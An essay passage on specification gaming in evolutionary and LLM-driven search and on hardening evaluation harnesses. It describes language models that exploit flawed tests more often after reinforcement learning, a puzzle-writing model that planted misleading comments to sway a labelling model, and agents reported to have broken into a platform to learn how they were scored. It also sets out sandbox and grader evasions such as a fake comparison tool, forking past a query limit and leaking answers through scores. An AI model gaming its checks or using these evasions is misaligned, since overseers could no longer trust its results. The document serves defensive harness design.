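Some harnesses use a trained model to compute the score, and evolutionary search can exploit that model's mistakes. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues about such a case in Rainbow Teaming, a project to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by type and keeps the best one in each cell. A prompt's fitness was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the language model's answer was unsafe.

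The search found prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier too. The classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with useless prompts. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool.

MAP-Elites should slow a takeover, because a candidate can displace only the occupant of its own cell. But that protection is weak against a flaw in the scoring itself. If a trick confuses the classifier regardless of the prompt's topic, versions of it can win many cells.

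ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, used a similar grid. One language model wrote each puzzle and another labelled the skills it required, which determined its cell. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments claiming that simple puzzles needed complex skills. The second model repeated these claims in its labels, so the grid filled with puzzles that seemed varied but weren't. Hiding the comments from the labelling model solved this.

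A learned simulator can have the same weakness. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to simulate part of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, to evolve a small controller inside the simulator. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing and made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy fails in the real game, usually because it depends on situations that were rare in the training data and that the simulator gets wrong. The controller could also read the simulator's internal state, which a player of the real game can't see.

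### How often trained models game a specification

The language models that write the mutations have often been trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts one model's weights towards answers that earn rewards, whereas evolution selects from a population of candidates. Like evolution, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so it may make a model more likely to write exploits.

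*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often models exploit a flawed task in eight settings. In one, a programming problem included a test that expected the wrong output, so a model could pass every test only by giving that output. The paper compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploitation was higher after training for all four, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

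The untrained models may have cheated less partly because they were less capable. In a data-entry task, some of them struggled to get far enough to have a chance to cheat. The pair with the smallest increase in cheating was also unusual because its "before" model had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models.

More reasoning also raised the rate slightly. All six models gamed their tasks more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling models not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate for all but one, which had started low, but this works only if someone already knows the exploit. Even a low rate would matter more in an evolutionary run than in these tests, because the run keeps the best of many attempts. If 3 percent of a model's edits contained an exploit, a run of 100 edits would include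 at least one 95 percent of the time.

Agents can also target their evaluation outside any evolutionary loop. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

### The missing base rates

None of this shows how likely an evolutionary run is to end in an exploit. Most of the known cases come from collections that looked for striking ones. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They posted the request online and wrote to researchers they thought might have a story. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are wholly or partly new, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and online posts.

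The collection also isn't an independent check on the earlier ones. Lehman and Clune helped organise both it and the 2020 collection, and a third author, Krakovna, compiled the best-known list of specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues show that exploits occur with many kinds of algorithm, which matters for their conclusion that such behaviour is commonplace. But we can't tell from their collection, or from the 2020 one, how often exploits occur.

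A useful estimate of the exploit rate would require counting all the runs, including the unremarkable ones, and inspecting every winner. Checking only suspicious winners would miss exploits with small effects, like the one that raised the Cloudcast result from 1.05 to 1.08. Knowing how often exploits appear without winning would also help, since they might have taken over in a longer run.

Oved and colleagues come closest, but their main audit covers one language model and five tasks, and it can only catch the kinds of failure they checked for. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues ran random mutation on the same harnesses, so how much difference a language model makes is also unmeasured.

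With one of the three search methods, all 40 winning programs in transaction scheduling scheduled every operation, but that sample is too small to rule out occasional exploits. If 7 percent of that method's runs ended in an exploit, 40 clean winners in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time.

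## Building an evaluation that is harder to game

Nobody knows how often evolutionary runs end in exploits, so it is safest to assume that a search will find any flaw it can reach. Organisers of programming contests have long worked on this assumption, because some contestants cheat on purpose. A contest judge is a harness that compiles each entry, runs it on hidden inputs, usually within time and memory limits, and compares the output with the correct answers.

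Forišek (2006), in *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, listed attacks on these judges, almost all of which he had tried on test installations. In one attack, the judge compared outputs with a tool called `fc`. A contestant's program printed nothing but created another program named `fc`, which the judge ran by mistake. The fake `fc` copied the correct output into the contestant's output file, reported no differences and deleted itself. GenProg's file-deleting candidate was noticed because it caused other broken candidates to get perfect scores, but this attack left the system unchanged, so the judge tested later entries normally.

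### Keeping the answers away from the candidate

Forišek advised that a contestant's program should have no access at all to the correct outputs, and that most such material should not even be on the machine. A harness can follow this advice by running each evaluation in a fixed order:

1. Copy the candidate and the test inputs into an empty sandbox.
2. Run the candidate until it finishes or reaches a limit.
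3. Stop every process that it started.
4. Copy its output to a separate scorer, which holds the correct answers.
5. Compare the two there.

A candidate program may be able to cheat if it shares a process with the code that checks it. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes an example based on a kind of task used since 2010 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. A program has to guess a secret number up to a million with at most 20 yes/no questions, and the checking code answers the questions and counts them. A cheating program can start a copy of itself, ask questions in the copy, send the answers back to the original and end the copy. The count in the original doesn't change, so the program can ask more than 20 questions.

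The organisers had given the checking code hard-to-guess names and made it write a secret string into the output, but some attempts to cheat still succeeded. Mareš concludes that nobody can maintain a proper boundary between two machine-code programs inside one process. A Python harness that imports a candidate and calls its function has the same weakness, which is how FunSearch's programs could change global variables.

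The scorer also has to treat the output as plain text or numbers. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens them, which would let the candidate run its own code inside the scorer.

The compiler needs to run in a sandbox too. Mareš shows that a few lines of assembly code can make a compiler copy any file it can read into the finished program. A candidate can therefore get any answers the compiler can read, even if the harness hides them before running the candidate.

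Running the scorer in a separate process delays each message between it and the candidate. The total delay is small when the candidate answers once, but it grows when the two exchange many messages, as in a game. A separate process also doesn't fix a scoring rule that is wrong.

### Starting each candidate clean

A fresh process starts with memory that the operating system has cleared, so a candidate can't find another program's answers there. GPU memory needs separate treatment, because libraries such as PyTorch reuse blocks without erasing them. The harness can fill the output block with random numbers before the candidate starts, so a kernel that does nothing returns wrong answers.

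The harness also has to clean up files between tests, not only between candidates. Forišek describes programs that worked something out on the first test, stored it in a temporary file and used it to save time on later tests. The manual for *isolate*, a sandbox for programming contests, describes a suitable cycle: create or reset the sandbox, copy in the program and its inputs, run it, and clean up.

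Running each test in its own process adds start-up time. If loading a candidate's libraries takes 2 seconds, 10,000 candidates need 5.6 hours of loading with one test each and 56 hours with ten. A compromise is to use one process per candidate during the search and one per test when checking the winners.

### What the sandbox has to cover

A program can affect the rest of a machine only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. In *A New Contest Sandbox*, Mareš and Blackham (2012) went through the Linux system calls looking for ways to cheat. The table combines their list with evasions that Forišek and Mareš describe.

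| What a program may do | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Read or change the judge's files | A private set of files, with a cap on disk space |
| Kill the judge's processes | A private list of processes, so that it can't see any others |
| Send data to another machine | No network devices |
| Start a second process to do the work, and sleep meanwhile | A limit on the processor time of all its processes together |
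| Wait forever for something that never becomes available | A limit on elapsed time |
| Compute in short bursts between the moments when the system checks what is running | Exact accounting of processor time, which Linux adopted in 2007 |
| Store data in network buffers, outside its own memory | A memory limit that includes what the system holds for it |
| Spread over several processor cores to get more fast cache memory | Tying all its processes to one core |

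Two Linux features provide most of this isolation and measurement. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes. Control groups add up the processor time and memory the whole group uses.

Older sandboxes paused the program at every system call and checked the request. Mareš points out that a program with two threads can get around this. One thread asks to open a permitted file, and after the sandbox approves the request, the other thread replaces the file's name in memory with a forbidden one. Sandboxes that use namespaces prevent this by leaving the forbidden file out of the file system the program can access.

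The older method was also slow. In a test by Mareš and Blackham, a program that made a million system calls took 3.56 seconds both without a sandbox and in theirs, but 9.26 seconds in the older kind. Their sandbox relies on the Linux kernel having no security bugs. gVisor relies less on Linux because it puts a second, smaller kernel between the program and Linux, but Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, calls the overhead of intercepting system calls one of gVisor's most fundamental performance problems.

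Mareš and Blackham had no proof that their list of risks was complete, and say that a proof would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct. In 1973, Lampson had the same doubt about listing every channel. But Mareš still maintains the sandbox, *isolate*, and several contest systems use it, according to IOI's project page.

### Clocks and test order

Some contests forbid programs from reading the time. Mareš and Blackham decided not to enforce such a rule, because a program has many other ways to estimate time. For example, it could read the processor register that counts cycles since the machine started, or run a second thread that does nothing but count.

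An easier defense is to make timing uninformative. Loading every image into memory before the evaluation removes the disk signal that the image classifier reportedly used. This takes 1 GB of memory for 10,000 images of 100 KB each. Images in the processor's cache still load faster, so the harness should also reshuffle the images for each candidate.

Randomizing the order of the tests helps only if the candidate can't predict it. A candidate that runs in the same process as the harness may be able to read the state of the random number generator and predict the next test. Randomness can also change an exploit instead of removing it, as when Ofria's digital organisms began to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

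When the goal is a fast program, the harness can count instructions instead of measuring time. For a program that does the same thing each time, the count barely changes between runs, so the search has little noise to select on. But instructions take different amounts of time. Mareš estimates that reading from main memory takes about five times as long as reading from the largest cache. A search that minimises instructions may therefore replace many quick ones with fewer slow ones and produce a slower program.

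An evaluation that still measures real time needs a machine that runs at a steadier speed. Mareš (2011), in *Fairness of Time Constraints*, explains that modern hardware and operating systems are designed to do as much work as possible, which makes consistent time limits awkward. For its 2026 contest, the IOI planned to use grading machines with Turbo Boost, Hyper-Threading and frequency scaling switched off, because these features make a processor's speed vary with its load. Without them, the machines run more slowly but more consistently.

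### Checking every rule, and counting errors as failures

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) evolved programs to pack 26 circles into a unit square without overlap. The score is the sum of the radii, and the best human result is 2.634. In some runs, the top score was over 10 billion.

A little geometry rules that out. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is greatest when all the circles are equal. So

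r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

and any higher score must come from an error or an exploit. A limit like this costs one line of code, but it misses exploits that score 2.7. A complete check tests that each circle is inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap.

A harness should accept a packing only if the distance between every two centres is at least the sum of their radii. If it instead rejects a packing when a distance is less than the sum, a packing with a NaN radius will pass, because both comparisons are false when a radius is NaN.

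The same approach works for crashes and missing files. The score starts at zero, and the candidate gets credit only if everything goes right:

```
if the correct answers are missing: stop the whole run
score = 0
if the candidate ended normally
   and its output exists and has the right length
   and every rule holds:
       score = the measured result
```

The first line separates a broken harness from a broken candidate. If the correct answers are missing, no candidate should get a score, but this means a faulty disk can stop a long run overnight. Counting a crash as a loss suits tasks that a candidate does alone, because in a game it rewards players for crashing their opponents.

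A harness can only check the rules that someone wrote down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as designs from an earlier study and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to rule out. In another project, evolution inferred layers of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. It produced chaotic piles of rock, which nobody had thought to exclude either. These layouts scored very well by a standard criterion in geology, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of such data could accept them.

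### The channel that no sandbox closes

Even a perfectly isolated candidate affects the search through its score, and the score reveals something about the correct answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the harness returns the exact number of right answers. Anyone who can submit guesses can recover every answer:

1. Answer "no" to all 100 questions. The score is the number of questions whose answer is "no".
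2. Change the first guess to "yes". If the score rises, the answer is "yes". If it falls, the answer is "no".
3. Do the same for the next 98 questions, one at a time.

The first score then gives the last answer, because it shows how many answers are "no" in total. That makes 100 scores.

Cleverer methods need fewer scores, but none can guarantee success with fewer than 16. Each score has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so 15 scores have at most 101¹⁵, or about 1.16 × 10³⁰, possible combinations. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, so some sets would produce the same 15 scores.

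An evolutionary algorithm can carry out a version of this attack without anyone planning it. Suppose a candidate contains a table of 100 guesses, half of them wrong, and each mutation flips one at random. If the algorithm keeps only the flips that raise the score, all 100 guesses will be correct after about 450 evaluations on average, but the table won't help the candidate answer new questions.

Other feedback can also leak information about the tests. Mareš considers a contest that reports the time and memory used on each test. A program can choose its memory use from 256 values and its running time from 49 distinguishable ones, so it can leak about 13 bits per test, or 130 bits per submission with ten tests. He recommends reporting only summaries, such as the longest running time over all the tests. *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels* points out that a contestant who knows the test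 inputs can write a program that looks up the answers, which is as fast as a program can be.

The IOI's scientific committee also counts it as cheating to extract test data through the feedback and then build solutions adapted to those tests. Such a rule can deter students, but it has no effect on an evolutionary algorithm.

### The Ladder

Rounding the score helps only a little. If the harness rounds to the nearest 5 points, each score still has 21 possible values, and the minimum number of scores needed to work out the answers to 100 yes/no questions rises only from 16 to 23.

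*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works with rounded scores in competitions like those on Kaggle, where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many random sets of guesses, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 yes/no labels and 1,000 random submissions, about 500 are kept. Each is right on about 50.6 percent of the labels, and their majority vote is right on about 61 percent, though it would be right only half the time on new data.

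Their defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. Let L be the share of wrong answers in a new submission, B the best share reported so far and η (eta) a margin that the organiser chooses. Then

- if L < B − η, the Ladder reports L, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and this becomes the new B
- otherwise, it reports B again.

With a margin of η = 0.05, a candidate with 50 of 100 guesses wrong has to correct at least six at once before its score changes. A mutation that flips six random guesses corrects all six about once in 75 tries, and the odds get worse as fewer wrong guesses remain. The harness also hides real improvements smaller than the margin, which the search might have built on.

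Blum and Hardt proved that, however participants choose their submissions, the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels. The error of Kaggle's method can grow as √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 submissions on 4,000 labels give 0.12 for the Ladder and 0.5 for Kaggle's method. With only 100 labels, the Ladder's figure rises to 0.41, which is too large to be useful for a score between 0 and 1, so the guarantee needs a large test set.

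They also tested a version that sets its own margin from the variation between submissions. Under the random-guess attack with 4,000 labels, its score was off by no more than chance would explain, while the score from Kaggle's method was badly wrong. To see how it affected honest participants, they ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. It changed only a few places in the top ten, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

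This version protects less well against mutation when the test is small. With 100 labels, it ignores a single corrected guess but reports an improvement when two are corrected at once. A search that flipped two random guesses at a time would therefore correct all 50 wrong ones after about 6,800 evaluations instead of 450. That is 15 times as many, but still a short run for an evolutionary algorithm.

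A participant with several accounts also weakens the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed to keep the error within a given size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An evolutionary run with separate populations has the same problem if each population has its own Ladder, so the harness should use a single Ladder for the whole run.

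### Held-out tests and fresh inputs

Kaggle keeps part of its test data for a private leaderboard, which determines the final ranking. In the competition that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 test cases determined the public scores and 8,400 the private ones. Researchers can likewise score the winner of an evolutionary run on tests that played no part in selection. A candidate that relies on a memorised table of answers will fail these tests, but one that exploits the harness may still pass. And if the researchers change the search after seeing the result, information about the held-out tests starts to leak into the search as well.

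If a program can generate tests, the harness can use new ones in each generation, so a table of old answers no longer helps a candidate. But scores from different generations are no longer comparable, so the harness must rescore the parents. In a population of 100 that keeps 20 parents and creates 80 new candidates per generation, rescoring increases the number of evaluations by 25 percent.

### Controls, second machines and reading the code

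Prevention sometimes fails, so a harness also needs ways to detect exploits. The easiest is to run a control, a program whose true score is known in advance. The trivial programs that Weimer recommended trying make good controls, and the harness can mix them in with the ordinary candidates throughout the run. If an empty program scores zero early in the run and gets a perfect score later, something has changed the harness. This check would have exposed the deletion of GenProg's target files as soon as the next control ran. Controls don't catch exploits that affect only the candidate that uses them.

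Re-scoring the winners on another machine catches some exploits, especially if that machine has a different kind of disk, processor and software version, since a candidate may rely on a quirk of the first machine. Having a second person write the second scorer from the task description alone helps more, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Writing a second scorer roughly doubles the work of building the harness, but only the winners need the extra runs.

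Reading code takes time, so it makes sense to start with the candidates that scored suspiciously well. Sudden jumps in score, scores near a theoretical limit and programs that seem too short all deserve a look. Some of these results will probably be genuine, like the multiplexer program that seemed to have too few rules but still got all its cases right.

### An agent that inspects the code

Ishibashi and colleagues automated code review in Vesper, a system in which coding agents write the modified programs. After the harness scores a candidate, another agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars flagged candidates from becoming parents.

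The researchers tested Vesper on the circle-packing task with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The Mini model did the inspecting in every case. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens, and in half the settings the agents could consult a database of past attempts. For the runs without inspection, the researchers removed every score above 3 before choosing the best.

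| Model writing the programs | Database of past attempts | Candidates flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Inspection never improved the best valid score. The researchers' claim that it helped the stronger model is true only if the comparison includes the impossible scores, which a simple upper limit would also have removed. Inspection also used tokens. In runs without the database, the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with inspection (338) than without it (452).

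The researchers conclude that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. The weaker model's runs partly support this, since even those without inspection produced no impossible scores. But the comparison covers only two models on one task. The inspector was also the model that wrote the programs it inspected, so it may have missed subtle exploits of the kind it would write itself.

Nobody checked the inspector's accuracy by reading a sample of the programs. Even the number it flagged is uncertain, because the paper gives 26 of 338 in one place and 29 of 352 in another. To see why accuracy matters, suppose 27 of 338 candidates are exploits, and the inspector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 311. It would flag about 24 exploits and 16 legitimate programs, so about 40 percent of its flags would be wrong. It would also have a 94 percent chance of missing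 at least one exploit (1 − 0.9²⁷).

An exploit that gets past the inspector keeps its high score and becomes a parent. Selection then favours exploits that look legitimate, so the inspector would probably become less accurate as the run went on. An inspector should therefore supplement isolation and strict checks, and a person should read a random sample of both the programs it flags and those it approves.

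### Patching one flaw at a time

Most researchers in these stories found an exploit, fixed the flaw and started again. That didn't work in William Punch's carbon search. After a patch stopped the algorithm from putting every atom at the same point, it produced results that broke another physical law. When the physicists questioned these violations, Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had allowed them.

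Peter Krcah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and, without jumping, kicked off and toppled over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before.

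Isolation would not have helped either of them, because the fault was in what they measured. For GenProg, isolation would have been better than patching the harness. A harness that protects the target files from deletion may still let a candidate overwrite them or replace the tool that compares its output with them. Keeping the files and the tool on a separate scorer stops all three, as well as other ways of tampering that nobody has thought of.

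Patches also vary in how much they cover. Banning atoms in the same place still allows atoms that almost touch, while requiring a minimum distance between atoms prevents both. Forišek found programming contest systems that searched each program's text for forbidden system calls, and he got around several by disguising the calls. He recommended checking which calls a program makes when it runs.

Isolating the candidate first therefore makes sense, because it removes many exploits without anyone having to predict them. Researchers still have to find and patch mistakes in the scoring and the tests one by one. They lose the whole run if they discover a mistake at the end, so it helps to look for mistakes beforehand.

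### Using evolution to test the harness

Evolution can help find flaws in an evaluation. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to play the arcade game *Q\*bert*. After finishing the first level, one evolved player triggered a bug that kept the game from advancing. The platforms blinked, and the player collected points until time ran out, scoring nearly a million when the previous best was about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

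Researchers can look for such flaws by using a task that no program can solve legitimately. For example, they can replace the correct labels of an image test with coin flips, using new flips for every evaluation, and run the evolutionary search as usual. Nothing in the images predicts a coin flip, so any candidate that keeps scoring well above 50 percent must be getting its answers from the harness or interfering with the score. Researchers can then read its code, fix the flaw and repeat the search. This method does not find flaws that depend on the real task, such as a test that accepts an empty list from a sorting program.

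Another option is to reward candidates directly for breaking the evaluation. The harness can plant a dummy answer file and give points to any candidate that reads or changes it, or that makes an empty program score above zero. If a language model writes the mutations, the prompt can ask for programs that raise the score without solving the task.

A search that finds no exploits gives only limited reassurance. If 10,000 candidates produce none, and each had the same independent chance p of containing one, then p is probably below 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the search would find nothing only about 5 percent of the time. But a real run of 100,000 candidates could still contain about 30 exploits, any one of which could take over the population.
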